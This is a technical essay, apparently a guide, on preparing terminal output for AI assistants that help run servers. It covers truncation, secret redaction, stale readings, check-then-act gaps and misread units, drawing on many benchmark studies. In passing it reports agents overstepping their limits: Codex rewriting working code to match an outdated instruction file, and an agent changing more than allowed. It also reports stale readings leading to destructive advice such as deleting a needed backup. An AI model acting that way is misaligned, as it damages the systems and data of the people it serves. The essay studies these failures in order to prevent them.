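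| 200 rules written by people | 24.3% ± 2.2 | 17.9% |
| Rules that adapt during the work | 25.9% ± 1.5 | 10.8% |

The ranges overlap, so the table doesn't show that adaptive rules beat raw output. Summaries saved the most tokens, but agents completed fewer tasks with them than with raw output, which is a reason to be wary of them. The adaptive system doesn't cut output that contains an explicit error, so it would pass all 900 lines of the `shop-api` log to the model. That saves no tokens but keeps line 212. The system also replaces a rule with a more cautious one if the agent asks for the full output or repeats the command.

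Sometimes an agent can finish a task only if the text it is given is shortened. *SWE-Pruner* (2026) describes a task that failed when the context overflowed and succeeded once a pruning model had removed irrelevant material.

Most output needs no cutting. In Kumar's data, the median output had between 118 and 286 tokens, depending on the model and the software around it. The data excluded runs that reached their step limit, which may be the ones with the longest logs. System logs could well be longer than the output of coding tools, too. The number of turns explained 84% of the variation in cost, while the average size of the outputs explained 4%. A cut that forces the agent to run another command may therefore increase the total cost.

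Anyone who sets an output limit should record how often outputs reach it. *Harness or Model?* (2026) compared limits of 100,000 and 30,000 bytes on 12 programming tasks, but the comparison was inconclusive because the logs contained only the first 2,000 characters of each output, too few to show whether any output had reached either limit.

### How secrets get into the text, and where it goes

Ordinary diagnostic commands print secrets. `env` lists environment variables, which many programs use to receive passwords and keys. Settings files often contain a database password. `ps aux` shows the arguments of running programs, which occasionally include a password, and a program may write all of these to its debug log at start-up.

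Agents have made debug messages riskier, because text that once stayed on a developer's screen now goes to a model. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 17,022 "skills", packages of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an agent. It found credential security issues in 520 of them. Print or logging statements caused 73.5% of the issues that were due to carelessness rather than malice.

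That figure is a share of the problems, not of all skills. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) looked for the same fault in another registry, which had roughly 49,000 skills. An automatic search found 433 with signs of a credential near a print statement, and a manual check confirmed a real secret in only 22. The true number is higher, since this method can't find secrets that appear only when the program runs. Even so, most skills don't leak, and the more common danger for an operations team is probably its own `env` listing.

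Once the text leaves the terminal, copies can accumulate in several places:

- **The provider.** With the standard RHEL assistant, messages go to an outside model provider, and by using it, customers agree that Red Hat can use them. Termy sends its 50 lines to OpenAI or Google.
- **The assistant's history.** RHEL keeps past conversations in `/var/lib/command-line-assistant/history.db`, which is unencrypted by default. `c history --clear` empties a user's history.
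- **The recording.** RHEL's capture mode writes the screen to `terminal.log` in the user's home directory. whai deletes its session log when the user leaves the recorded shell.
- **The rest of the conversation.** A secret in the context remains available to later turns, including any in which an attacker's text is present.

Red Hat also offers a preview version for disconnected machines, with a small model that runs locally. This keeps the text away from outside providers, but the answers are probably worse. If someone has already sent a working key to a provider, the safe response is to replace the key, because deleting the local history does not delete anything the provider has stored.

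### How redaction works and what it misses

Redaction replaces secrets before the text leaves the machine. Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Redactor*, built a typical version, which works like this:

1. The software searches for text with a known shape. For example, `\bAKIA[0-9A-Z]{16}\b` matches one kind of Amazon access key: the letters AKIA and 16 capitals or digits. Each `\b` requires a word boundary.
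2. It replaces each match with a labelled placeholder, such as `[AWS_KEY_1]`. The same value always gets the same placeholder, so the model can still tell that two lines contain the same key.
3. It keeps the list of real values in memory and never writes it to disk.
4. It puts the real values back into the model's reply, so that a suggested command works.

(The same substitution can blank out fields that outsiders write, which matters for prompt injection.)

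Pattern matching is reliable only for secrets with a distinctive format. Agyemang and colleagues tested 300 synthetic configuration files and code snippets. With patterns alone, 52.1% of the sensitive items got through, at least in part. Adding software that recognises names and places reduced this to 31.8%, and 16.2% still got through word for word. The patterns caught Amazon keys and login tokens but missed passwords and host names, which can look like any other word. Patterns for local formats can help. On a separate set of documents, adding one for employee numbers cut leaks of those numbers from 79.8% to zero.

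Patterns also miss secrets that they should match. *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection* (Mishra, 2026) generated keys from the rules of Mishra's own scanner and placed them in different surroundings. In ten everyday settings, such as quoted text and web addresses, the right rule caught at least 99.7% of keys. For keys that ended in a hyphen, it caught 52%. These misses happen because the final `\b` matches only where exactly one side is a letter, digit or underscore, so it fails between a hyphen and a quotation mark. One in 64 keys for the mail service SendGrid ends in a hyphen, and the scanner missed those without warning. Gitleaks, a popular scanner, accepted only certain characters after a key, a different fault that affected six of the nine key types it could detect.

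A long key can wrap at the edge of a terminal window, and a screen capture may then split it into two lines that match no redaction pattern. In tmux, `capture-pane -J` rejoins wrapped lines.

Results on real systems are no better. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested scanners on 194 known secrets in live web applications. TruffleHog, another popular scanner, found 71 of them with only 8 false alarms. The secrets it reports are therefore usually real, but a clean scan is weak evidence that there are none. Web code differs from command output, so the exact detection rate won't carry over.

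Searches for secrets also raise false alarms. In the check of 433 skills, the search mistook host names, file paths and values that the program had already masked for secrets. A second model can sort real secrets from lookalikes. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) trained one with 8 billion parameters, small enough to run locally, and it separated 1,500 real secrets from 1,500 harmless strings almost perfectly. But it judged only strings that patterns had already picked out, so it can't find secrets that the patterns miss.

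### When redaction removes the evidence

A team might respond to these gaps by redacting much more, but this can also remove useful information. In *RedacBench* (2026), a test of how well models redact text, one strong method removed 80.9% of the sensitive statements but kept only 37.6% of the harmless information. Agyemang and colleagues used a small model to compare answers to original and redacted versions of configuration questions, and it chose the answer to the original 80% of the time. They tested only 50 questions, so the figure is rough.

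In the `shop-api` log, masking every host name and path would turn line 212 into "cannot read [PATH]" and the next line into "connection to [HOST] refused". This would hide the fact that the program is trying `localhost` when the database is on another machine. Masking can also hide a fault in the secret itself. An empty `DB_PASSWORD` may be the whole problem, but a tool that replaces everything after the equals sign with `[REDACTED]` conceals it. The placeholder should therefore show the type of value and whether it is empty.

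It is safer not to print secrets in the first place. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) argues that agents should never hold reusable credentials and should instead name the service they want, leaving separate software to add the key to the request. The paper's test covers one commercial product in its authors' own account, but the principle is sound. In bash, `compgen -e` lists the names of environment variables without printing their values. The more obvious `env | cut -d= -f1` is not safe, because it prints any line without an equals sign in full, including most lines of a private key.

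The software should redact secrets from the full text before it shortens the output or saves a long output to a file. If it shortens the output first, it can cut a key in half, and the remaining half no longer matches the redaction pattern. It can also remove the header that identifies a private key and leave the key's contents.

### One block, before and after

This is the `shop-api` output as a recorder might capture it. The dots stand for lines omitted here, and the key is a dummy from Amazon's documentation.

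```
INFO  shop-api 4.2.1 starting
DEBUG DB_USER=shop
DEBUG DB_PASSWORD=trawler-sunset-41
DEBUG AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID=AKIAIOSFODNN7EXAMPLE
  ...
WARN  cannot read /etc/shop/db.conf: Permission denied, using defaults
ERROR localhost:5432 connection refused (attempt 1)
  ...
ERROR localhost:5432 connection refused (attempt 686)
ERROR giving up
INFO  stopped
```

The version for the model has a header and line numbers. The software first replaced the two secrets, then kept the first four lines, the last three, and the first example of each kind of warning or error.

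```
host:      web-02 (production)
command:   /opt/shop/bin/shop-api --debug
user:      shop
started:   2026-12-04 09:12:07 UTC
exit code: 1
streams:   standard output and errors, merged
size:      900 lines, 9 shown, 2 values redacted

  1  INFO  shop-api 4.2.1 starting
  2  DEBUG DB_USER=shop
  3  DEBUG DB_PASSWORD=[PASSWORD_1, not empty]
  4  DEBUG AWS_ACCESS_KEY_ID=[AWS_KEY_1]
     [CUT: lines 5-211, no warnings or errors.
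      To read them: sed -n '5,211p' /tmp/shop-redacted.log]
212  WARN  cannot read /etc/shop/db.conf: Permission denied, using defaults
213  ERROR localhost:5432 connection refused (attempt 1)
     [CUT: lines 214-897, same as 213 except for the attempt number]
898  ERROR localhost:5432 connection refused (attempt 686)
899  ERROR giving up
900  INFO  stopped
```

The pattern for Amazon keys catches the value on line 4. No pattern would recognise `trawler-sunset-41` as a password, so the software needs a second rule that masks the value of any variable with a name like `PASSWORD`, `SECRET` or `TOKEN`. That rule would miss the same password if the program printed it in an error message without the variable name, so the software should also search the whole text for every value it has already masked.

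## Keeping the assistant's picture up to date

The header on the `shop-api` block gives a start time of 09:12:07. Suppose an administrator corrects the permissions of `/etc/shop/db.conf` at 09:15. The block still contains the warning that the program cannot read the file, so a model that reads the block at 09:20 may recommend a repair the administrator has already made.

Liu and colleagues define such a stale observation formally. Let $R$ be the source of an output, such as a file, and let $\text{read}_j(R)$ be what reading that source would return at step $j$. An output $o_i$ from an earlier step $i$ is stale at step $j$ if

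$$o_i \in C_j \quad \text{and} \quad o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R)$$

In words, the output is still in the context, and the same reading would now return something different.

This definition doesn't depend on the output's age. The processor type from last month is still correct, while a list of processes can be wrong within a second. *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents -- Until It Doesn't* (2026) calls any output stale once it is older than a fixed number of turns, which is easier to compute but doesn't account for whether anything changed. The definition here is stricter than most questions require. Disk figures become stale when disk usage grows by a single block, but a new reading matters only if it would change the assistant's advice.

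The only way to tell whether an output is stale is to read the source again or watch it for changes. Doing this for every fact on every turn would be slow, so an assistant needs rules for which facts to recheck and when.

### How often to read each fact again

| How the fact changes | Examples | When to read it again |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Operating system, processor type | At the start of a session, after an upgrade, and after connecting to another machine |
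| On an event | Settings files, installed packages, current cluster | After any command that could have changed it, and after a time limit in case someone else did |
| Continuously | Free disk, memory, load, running processes | Each time an answer depends on it |

*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) tested a schedule of this kind on a simulated company's software licences. An agent answered 180 questions, mostly from stored copies of the data. User accounts and licence assignments were refreshed daily, prices weekly and contract terms every 30 days. After 28 days, 4 answers were wrong because the data had changed since the last refresh, compared with 45 when the refreshes were switched off.

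The contract terms were 29 days old in both runs and caused none of these errors, because contracts rarely changed. All four errors under the schedule came from prices, which sometimes changed between weekly refreshes. The test used one model and invented data, so the error counts won't apply to a real system. It does support setting each limit by how often that fact changes.

A rough formula helps with choosing the limit. If changes happen at random at an average rate $\lambda$, the chance of at least one change in the time $\tau$ since the last reading is

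$$1 - e^{-\lambda\tau}$$

If a team edits a settings file once a week, an hour-old reading of it has a 0.6% chance of being out of date. During an outage, when someone may edit the file every ten minutes, the chance is 99.8%. An age limit for readings that works on a quiet day can therefore be much too long during an outage, when people most need the assistant.

Facts that people write down for the assistant also go out of date. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on projects whose instruction files no longer matched the code. Claude Code followed the existing code in 7.5% of choices and Codex in 0.8%. Adding one sentence raised these figures to 94.4% and 88.3%. Without that sentence, Codex rewrote working code to match the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, and the original tests then failed in 17 of those runs.

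A `TERMINAL.md` file should include a date and an instruction to trust the machine's current state over the file where they differ. But the assistant usually can't run a command to check whether the label "production" is still true, so it should stop and ask if anything contradicts that label.

### Repairing the context automatically

Liu and colleagues built a system called Concord that finds outdated outputs and repairs them. It works in three steps:

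1. **Registration.** When the agent reads a file, Concord records which file and lines the output came from, along with a fingerprint of the file's contents.
2. **Invalidation.** When the file changes, Concord looks up every output that came from it. An edit to line 200 doesn't affect an output that contains only lines 1 to 50.
3. **Repair.** If the change is small, Concord replaces the old text in the context. If it is large, Concord hides the old output from the model and requires the agent to read the file again.

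The test had 40 questions, each requiring facts from several documents that the agent could search and read as files. Before each run, the test software replaced a fact in the files with a plausible false one. As soon as the agent had read the false version, the software restored the original, so the agent's context no longer matched the file. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the original fact.

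| Help for the agent | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 1.56 million |
| An alert that the file had changed | 26 | 23 | 31 | 1.66 million |
| A required look at the old and new lines | 36 | 31 | 38 | 2.65 million |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 | 1.42 million |
| No false facts, for comparison | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0.92 million |

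The alert named the file but didn't include the new contents. GLM 5.2 answered correctly in 17 of 18 cases when it reread the file after an alert, but in only 6 of 22 when it didn't. Software that detects a change should therefore fetch the new value itself or require the model to reread the file, rather than just warn it.

Concord's perfect score comes from a test in which every task had the fault that Concord repairs. The test covered only files, and the prototype detects only changes made through the agent's own editing tool. It misses a colleague's edit in another terminal or a package update that replaces a file. Tracking free disk space would need a different method, such as measuring it at intervals.

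Concord also leaves the model's own conclusions unchanged. If the model has already written "the disk is full, so delete the backups" in a plan, that sentence remains after the repair. The token counts omit the computation that the provider can't reuse after such an edit, so Concord may save less money than the table suggests.

### When the model has the new value and uses the old one

Concord helps when the new value has not reached the model. But a model can also have both the old and new values in its context and answer with the old one. Guo and colleagues built a benchmark, Controlled In-Context Memory, for this failure.

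In the simplest version, a series of lines assigns new values to the same variable, and the model has to report the latest. In 331 of its 333 errors, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, gave an earlier value of the right variable. Larger models tolerate more updates. With 256 old values in the context, GPT-4o gave an old one on 32 of 36 prompts, while GPT-5 and Gemini answered all 36 correctly. A current model can probably pick out the latest disk reading from among a few old ones.

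Models have more trouble with long logs. In one test, they read a log of 2,048 warehouse or software-release operations and had to work out what was in a particular slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's failures were responses that reached the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when they received a snapshot of the final state instead of the log.

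Each operation in these logs depends on earlier ones, so the test measures both how well a model keeps track of successive changes and how well it chooses between old and new values. Either way, a model helping someone run servers should not have to reconstruct the current state of a cluster's programs from a day of events, because `kubectl get pods` returns it directly.

Guo and colleagues also studied the internal states of smaller open models to find out why they answer with an old value. They trained a simple classifier to read the current value from a model's internal state at the moment it answered. Even when the model gave an old value, its internal state still contained the current one, to which the classifier assigned an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen and 82.2% in Llama. With randomly shuffled labels, the figure was at most 6.4%.

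The difference was in attention, the mechanism that determines how much each earlier piece of text influences the next word. If $A_{\text{old}}$ is the attention on old values and $A_{\text{current}}$ the attention on the current one, the share that goes to old values is

$$\rho_{\text{old}} = \frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{old}} + A_{\text{current}}}$$

In Qwen, this share was 19.4 percentage points higher on wrong answers than on right ones, after adjusting for prompt length. Shifting attention towards the current value raised the accuracy of five models by 45 to 79 points, which is good evidence that attention contributes to the error. The method needs access to the model's internals and a program that has already identified the right value, so it isn't a ready-made fix.

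If a model gave equal weight to one current value and $k$ old ones left in its context, it would choose the current value with probability $1/(k+1)$, which is one in six with five old disk readings. Real models do much better because they also use order and wording, but each extra old value makes the current one harder to pick out.

Repeating the current value just before the question is a much simpler remedy. It raised accuracy from 16% to 99% in Qwen2.5-3B and from 5% to 98% in Mistral-7B, but only from 42% to 65% in Llama-3.1-8B. Repeating an old value near the question made Qwen2.5-7B give an old value in 75.5% to 94.5% of answers. Describing the repeated value as historical reduced the rate to 25.5%. A user who has just freed some disk space should therefore paste a new reading rather than repeat the old one, as in "the disk is 94% full, what can I delete?"

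### Outdated plans and memories

An agent can also carry on with a plan after the facts behind it have changed. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 tasks in which something changes partway through, such as a ticket price or a delivery route. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39% of them.

One common failure was "stale-state execution", in which a model kept making nearly the same request after a change had made it useless. One model, for example, repeatedly tried a blocked route. Other models changed their plan but never checked whether the new one had worked. An agent managing a server might similarly move a service to another machine and stop once the command succeeds, without noticing that the service has crashed there.

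Newer models still have trouble with changes during a task. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran 17 coding agents partway through a task, saved everything, and continued from that point twice, once with nothing changed and once with a relevant change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67.35% of the unchanged continuations and 24.79% of the changed ones. For Claude Fable 5.1, the rates were 62.01% and 18.33%. In the scenarios where earlier evidence had gone out of date, no agent ever succeeded in both continuations.

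That zero partly reflects strict scoring. In one case, the agent's code passed all the original tests, but the agent failed the scenario because it had not reread the current evidence after its last edit and had changed more than it was allowed to. So some of the failures may have produced working code. Strict scoring is reasonable for an agent with permission to delete things, because such an agent shouldn't rely on luck to be right.

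Huang and colleagues then gave five of the agents help in three stages: a notice that something had changed, a fresh reading, and removal of the conversation from before the change. Together these added 6.0 to 8.7 percentage points, though final success in both continuations was still only 10.9% to 17.5%. Removing the old conversation brought the largest gain in four of the five agents, which fits the attention findings. It is sensible to start a new conversation with fresh facts after a large change, such as restoring a database or moving to a new server.

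Starting a new conversation doesn't clear outdated facts if the assistant saves them between sessions. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes a saved fact out of date without directly contradicting it. For example, a user says they cycle to work and later mentions a broken leg. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave acceptable answers to 55.2% of the questions about these scenarios.

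The wording of the question made a large difference. When both remarks concerned the same fact, such as where the user lives, Gemini recognised 92% of the time that the old one no longer held if asked about it directly. The figure fell to 30% when the question assumed that the old fact was true. The scenarios are about everyday life, but administrators often ask questions that rest on such assumptions, such as "Since the database runs on web-02, how do I restart it there?"

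Saving the new fact is not enough to prevent this. One memory system, LightMem, retrieved the new information for 77.5% of the questions that assumed the old fact, but answered 99% of those questions incorrectly. Chao and colleagues got better results from a prototype that selects which old facts to retire when new information arrives. The prototype raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%.

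Software can check facts about a machine more often than facts about a person's life. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses this to test saved records before an agent acts. The system changes or removes one record at a time and observes whether the agent would still propose the same action. If the action depends on a record, the system verifies it with a read-only command, or asks the developer if no command can settle it. In 150 cases with corrupted records, the agent acted correctly 93.3% of the time with this check and 38.7% without it.

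Most of these tests create the fault deliberately, so they don't show how common it is. Peng and colleagues also examined 100 real coding sessions and found 40 chains of events in which an outdated fact may have led to a failure, a correction by the user or an unsafe change. The figure is rough because a model picked out the candidates and the later check covered only the quoted passages and their order, but it suggests that the problem also occurs outside benchmarks.

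### Whether models notice that time has passed

A model can't be relied on to request a new reading when the one it has is two hours old. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on whether to use an earlier output or call the tool again, and scored each by how often it agreed with human judges. Guessing would score 50%. The best model scored just above 55% without timestamps, and none scored above 65% with them. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect.

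The models called tools more often as the conversation got longer, which suggests they judged how much time had passed by the number of messages. Message count is a poor guide for server work, where a weekend can pass between two messages.

Those models are old now, but *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem in newer ones. In its test, a user books an appointment and returns to the conversation weeks after its date. The models reliably checked the clock, and some noted in their reasoning that the appointment had passed, but many still told the user to prepare for it. When the software stated that the date had passed, the error disappeared.

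Cheng and colleagues had also tried giving models the elapsed time as a number, with little improvement. The two experiments differ too much to compare directly, but together they suggest that software should tell the model whether a reading is still usable as well as how old it is. For example, "Read 20 minutes ago" leaves the model to decide whether a disk space reading is too old, so the software should add "Expired, read again before use" when it is.

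Timestamps are still worth including. *Before You Continue* (2026) tested whether chat assistants notice when the timing of an earlier event makes a request unsafe. Timestamping every message doubled the share of cases the assistants caught, compared with giving only the current time. Even so, they caught fewer than a third overall.

### A disk reading from twenty minutes ago

This invented example has a server whose `/var` filesystem holds logs and database backups.

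| Time | What happens | Actual use | Figure in the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The assistant reads the disk usage | 94% | 94% |
| 10:05 | A scheduled job deletes old logs | 58% | 94% |
| 10:20 | The user asks what to delete | 58% | 94% |

At 10:20, the assistant recommends deleting last month's database backup. The advice is reasonable given the figure in the context, but the disk now has plenty of room, and the company may need the backup.

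If the agent had run the cleanup itself, the software could have taken a new reading straight afterwards. Here a scheduled job did it, and nothing in the conversation shows that it ran. Only a time limit can catch this. With a limit of five minutes for disk readings, the software would measure again at 10:20 and add this line just before the user's question:

```
/var: 58% used (read 10:20 UTC). The 10:00 reading has EXPIRED.
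```

The line leaves out the old percentage because repeating an old value near the question makes the model more likely to use it. If possible, the software should also remove the 10:00 output from what the model reads.

The advice given at 10:20 is based on the new reading, but if a user saves a deletion command and runs it after lunch, the system may have changed by then.

### When a check and an action come apart

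Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. A program checks a condition, the condition changes, and the program acts as if it still held. *Mind the Gap* (2025) points out that agents create a gap like this between their tool calls, and nothing prevents the system from changing during it. The gap also includes the time a person takes to approve the command.

An observation can become too out of date to act on within a few seconds. In *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026), an agent had to click on a moving balloon. The software took the balloon's position from either the first observation or the latest one before the click, and the agent's response time was the same in every condition. At the higher speeds tested, clicks based on the first observation always missed, while clicks based on the latest always hit.

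Process numbers cause a similar problem on servers. Linux gives each running program, or process, a number, and `kill 48213` sends a stop request to whichever process has that number. After a process ends, Linux can eventually give its number to another.

Suppose `ps` shows that process 48213 is an import job that seems to be stuck. The agent proposes `kill 48213`, and the user goes to a meeting before approving it. The job finishes by itself, and a database backup that starts later gets the same process ID. When the user returns and approves the command, it stops the backup. Nothing in the command's text shows that the target has changed.

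This is rare, because Linux normally works through the higher numbers before it reuses lower ones. If a system starts 100 processes a second, the numbers begin to repeat after about five and a half minutes with the traditional limit of 32,768, and after nearly 12 hours with the limit of about 4.2 million on many current systems. An approval request left open overnight could last longer than either period.

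Checking again just before the action shortens the gap. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) does this for agents that operate a web browser. For a process, the agent can run `ps -o lstart=,args= -p 48213` and compare the start time and command with the earlier output. A small gap remains between this check and `kill`. If the import job runs as a service, `systemctl stop import.service` is better, because the service manager tracks which processes belong to the service. A program can also open a pidfd, a Linux handle that always refers to the same process, then check the process and send the signal through the handle.

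Many common tools can test a condition as part of the action:

| Command | When it refuses |
|---|---|
| `rmdir build` | The directory is not empty |
| `git push --force-with-lease=main:4f2a91c` | Someone has moved the remote branch from that commit |
| `kubectl scale deployment/shop --current-replicas=3 --replicas=5` | The number of copies is no longer three |
| `terraform apply saved.tfplan` | The state has changed since Terraform made the plan |

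The last of these could have helped in the DataTalks.Club incident. If the agent had saved a plan for deleting the duplicates before the archive arrived, Terraform would have rejected that plan once the state file was replaced.

These conditions cover only what the command tests. `rmdir` will delete an empty directory that another program is about to use, and `kubectl scale` will accept three copies of the wrong version.

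### A procedure for keeping facts current

1. **Stamp each output.** A header like the one on the `shop-api` block is enough, provided that every time in it is in UTC, because mixed time zones make ages wrong.
2. **Expire it.** Each kind of fact gets a time limit based on how often it changes, and a shorter one during an incident. The software also expires a fact when it sees a command that could have changed it. It marks the output as expired in words and, where it can, removes the old value.
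3. **Read again before any change.** Before a command that deletes, overwrites or restarts something, the agent takes a new reading of every fact that the decision depends on, even if the old reading has not expired. With an assistant that only suggests commands, the user does this and pastes the result.
4. **Make the command test the condition.** If the tool has no such option, a short script can do it. This one deletes the backup in the disk example only if `/var` is still at least 90% full:

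```
use=$(df --output=pcent /var | tail -n 1 | tr -dc '0-9')
[ "$use" -ge 90 ] && rm /var/backups/db-2026-11.dump
```

The script deletes nothing at 58%, whether the user runs it at 10:20 or after lunch. It also deletes nothing if `df` fails, because the test then has no number to compare.

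## Reading numbers and results correctly

Even a disk reading taken ten seconds ago can lead to bad advice if the model mistakes kilobytes for bytes. The wrong answer looks as precise as the right one. An experienced administrator would probably notice the error, but many people who ask an assistant for help would not.

### Five readings that easily go wrong

The outputs below are invented but typical of a Linux server. `free -m` shows memory in units of 1,024 × 1,024 bytes, which most people call megabytes:

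```
$ free -m
        total   used   free   shared   buff/cache   available
Mem:    15900   3900    300      210        11700       11400
```

Linux fills spare memory with copies of recently read files and drops them when a program needs the room. On this server, only 300 MB of 15,900 MB is free, and a hasty reader would report that 98% of the memory is in use. The `available` column estimates how much programs could still get, which here is 11,400 MB, or 72% of the total, so this server doesn't need more memory.

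```
$ df /var
Filesystem   1K-blocks       Used   Available   Use%   Mounted on
/dev/sdb1     52428800   47185920     5242880    90%   /var
```

`df` reports sizes in blocks of 1,024 bytes, so the filesystem has 52,428,800 × 1,024 = 53,687,091,200 bytes, which is 50 GiB (1 GiB is 1,024³ bytes). A reader who mistakes the blocks for bytes gets 52 MB, and might say that a 100 MB file won't fit when there are 5 GiB free.

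```
$ uptime
14:20:07 up 40 days, 3:12, 2 users, load average: 12.00, 11.80, 11.90
```

The load average is roughly the number of processes running or waiting to run. On a machine with 4 processor cores, a load of 12 means three processes per core, so some have to wait. On 16 cores, it means 0.75 per core. `uptime` prints the load average but not the number of cores, which `nproc` prints. Linux also counts processes waiting for the disk, so a high load may come from a slow disk while the processor is nearly idle.

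```
$ ip -s link show eth0        (shortened)
RX:   packets   errors   dropped
    801234567      480         0
```

This network card's count of 480 receive errors is a counter, which only goes up, unlike a gauge such as free memory. If it started when the machine did, 40 days ago, the average is 12 errors a day among some 20 million packets. That average could still hide a fault that began this morning, so it helps to read the counter again after a few minutes.

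```
2026-12-04T14:02:11Z ERROR payment service unreachable
```

A user in New York says the checkout page broke at 09:05. The `Z` in the error's timestamp means UTC, which is five hours ahead of New York in December, so the page broke at 14:05 UTC, three minutes after this error. A reader who ignores the `Z` places the error almost five hours after the complaint and dismisses it.

### Five kinds of error

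| Kind of error | Example |
|---|---|
| Copying | Writing 5,242,880 for 52,428,800 |
| Unit | Taking blocks for bytes, or UTC for local time |
| Meaning | Taking `free` for all the memory that programs can get |
| Comparison | Judging a load without the number of cores, or a count without the period |
| Arithmetic | Dividing 480 by 40 and getting 16 |

Arithmetic errors and errors in reading data need different remedies. A calculator prevents arithmetic errors, but the result will still be wrong if the assistant takes a number from the wrong column.

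Copying and arithmetic are harder for a language model than for ordinary software because the model reads a number in pieces. Llama 3's tokenizer, for example, splits digits into groups of up to three from the left. The size of `/var` becomes `524`, `288`, `00` and its free space becomes `524`, `288`, `0`, so two numbers that differ by a factor of ten differ only in their final piece. *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems* (Zhang, Qin and Chen, 2026) cites earlier work that found this splitting makes models worse at judging the size of numbers. Models largely learn to compensate, but "50 GiB" is still easier for them to read than eight digits.

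### What goes wrong in failed diagnoses

The best evidence on how agents misread live systems comes from root cause analysis, the task of finding which component caused a failure. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Systematically Fail at Cloud Root Cause Analysis?*, tested five models on 335 recorded failures from a telecoms system, a bank and an online shop. The agent had logs, metrics and request traces, and had to identify which component failed, when and why. Within the agent, a controller planned the investigation, and an executor wrote and ran Python code and sent back a summary in words.

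The models got all three answers right in only 3.9% to 12.5% of cases. A model sorted the errors in the 1,675 runs into twelve types, and the researchers checked every classification. Seven types concern the reasoning itself:

| Error | Share of runs | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Invented interpretation of the data | 71.2% | 66.9–79.5% |
| Skipped a relevant component or metric | 63.9% | 53.7–73.5% |
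| Took a symptom for the cause | 39.9% | 34.2–45.4% |
| Wrote faulty code | 27.2% | 1.8–65.5% |
| Used only one kind of telemetry | 26.9% | 12.2–39.3% |
| Looked at the wrong time | 23.3% | 14.0–33.9% |
| Did not check a finding against another source | 18.6% | 11.9–35.4% |

In the most common error, the controller interpreted real data in a way that was coherent but that the values did not support. The time errors came mainly from time zones. Kim and colleagues sensibly suggest converting the times before giving them to the model instead of instructing it to adjust for the difference.

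They also tried to fix the reasoning with better instructions, using Claude Sonnet 4 on 70 of the bank failures. When the agent had to write a hypothesis for each kind of metric, it looked at more kinds of data but misinterpreted what it found about as often as before. Another version described the common errors and told the agent to avoid them. The agent acknowledged these errors in its reasoning but still made them.

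Changing what the two parts sent each other worked better. When the executor returned its code and complete output, including error messages, communication errors fell by up to about 15 percentage points. Fully correct diagnoses also rose, but only from 0 to 2 of 41 for GPT-5 mini and from 1 to 3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is too few to support a firm conclusion. Each step used 24.8% more tokens, but the agents needed fewer steps, so total token use barely changed.

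Kim and colleagues blame the agent's design for the invented interpretations, because all five models had high rates of them. But all five used the same design, so the experiment can't show whether the cause is the design or a weakness the models share. Misinterpretation also can't explain every failure. On average, 92.5% of runs missed at least one of the three answers, so at least a fifth of all runs failed without any misinterpretation.

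Riddell, Riddell and colleagues (2026), in *Stalled, Biased, and Confused*, removed most of the data handling to examine the reasoning alone. They ran 48,000 scenarios with six open models of 3 to 104 billion parameters. The models received ready-made alerts. For metrics, software raised an alert when a value left the range

$$\mu \pm 3\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the metric's average over a period and $\sigma$ its standard deviation, and the alert stated whether the value was too high or too low. The software had therefore already done the comparison.

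Even the best model included the right component and fault among its three guesses in only 36% of cases on the simpler system and 9% on the other. GPT-5 examined 3,073 of the runs for sixteen types of reasoning failure and found about five types per run. Arithmetic errors were rare throughout, though the ready-made alerts left little to calculate. Misread metrics, such as a rise taken for a fall or a counter taken for a gauge, persisted across the models, and planning steps in advance made little difference.

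Four other failures had the clearest link to wrong diagnoses:

- settling on one explanation too early
- repeating steps without progress
- choosing evidence arbitrarily
- keeping a belief after the evidence had contradicted it

Each kind of bad reasoning was associated with a drop of at least 15 percentage points in correct answers, and with a correct answer being at least 45% less likely. These are correlations, and a difficult case could cause both the bad reasoning and the wrong answer. Still, a single misread number is probably less harmful if the agent keeps investigating and is open to revising its conclusion.

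### Newer models and long columns of numbers

Those models are now old or small. *TraceBench* (Bendinelli, Dox and Holz, 2026) tested newer ones on measurements from simulated physical systems, such as a bouncing ball. In some simulations, one property, such as gravity or the ball's bounciness, changed partway through. The agents could run code and had to say which property had changed, if any. Guessing would score 18.9%.

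| Model | Little noise | Four times the noise | Four times the noise, no description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 83.3% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.3% | 59.3% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.0% | 56.0% | 31.3% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 29.3% | 30.0% | – |

The three strongest agents worked mostly from numbers their code printed, on average more than 4,600 per session, and hardly ever looked at a chart. So strong models can get a lot out of plain console output, and their successors can probably get more.

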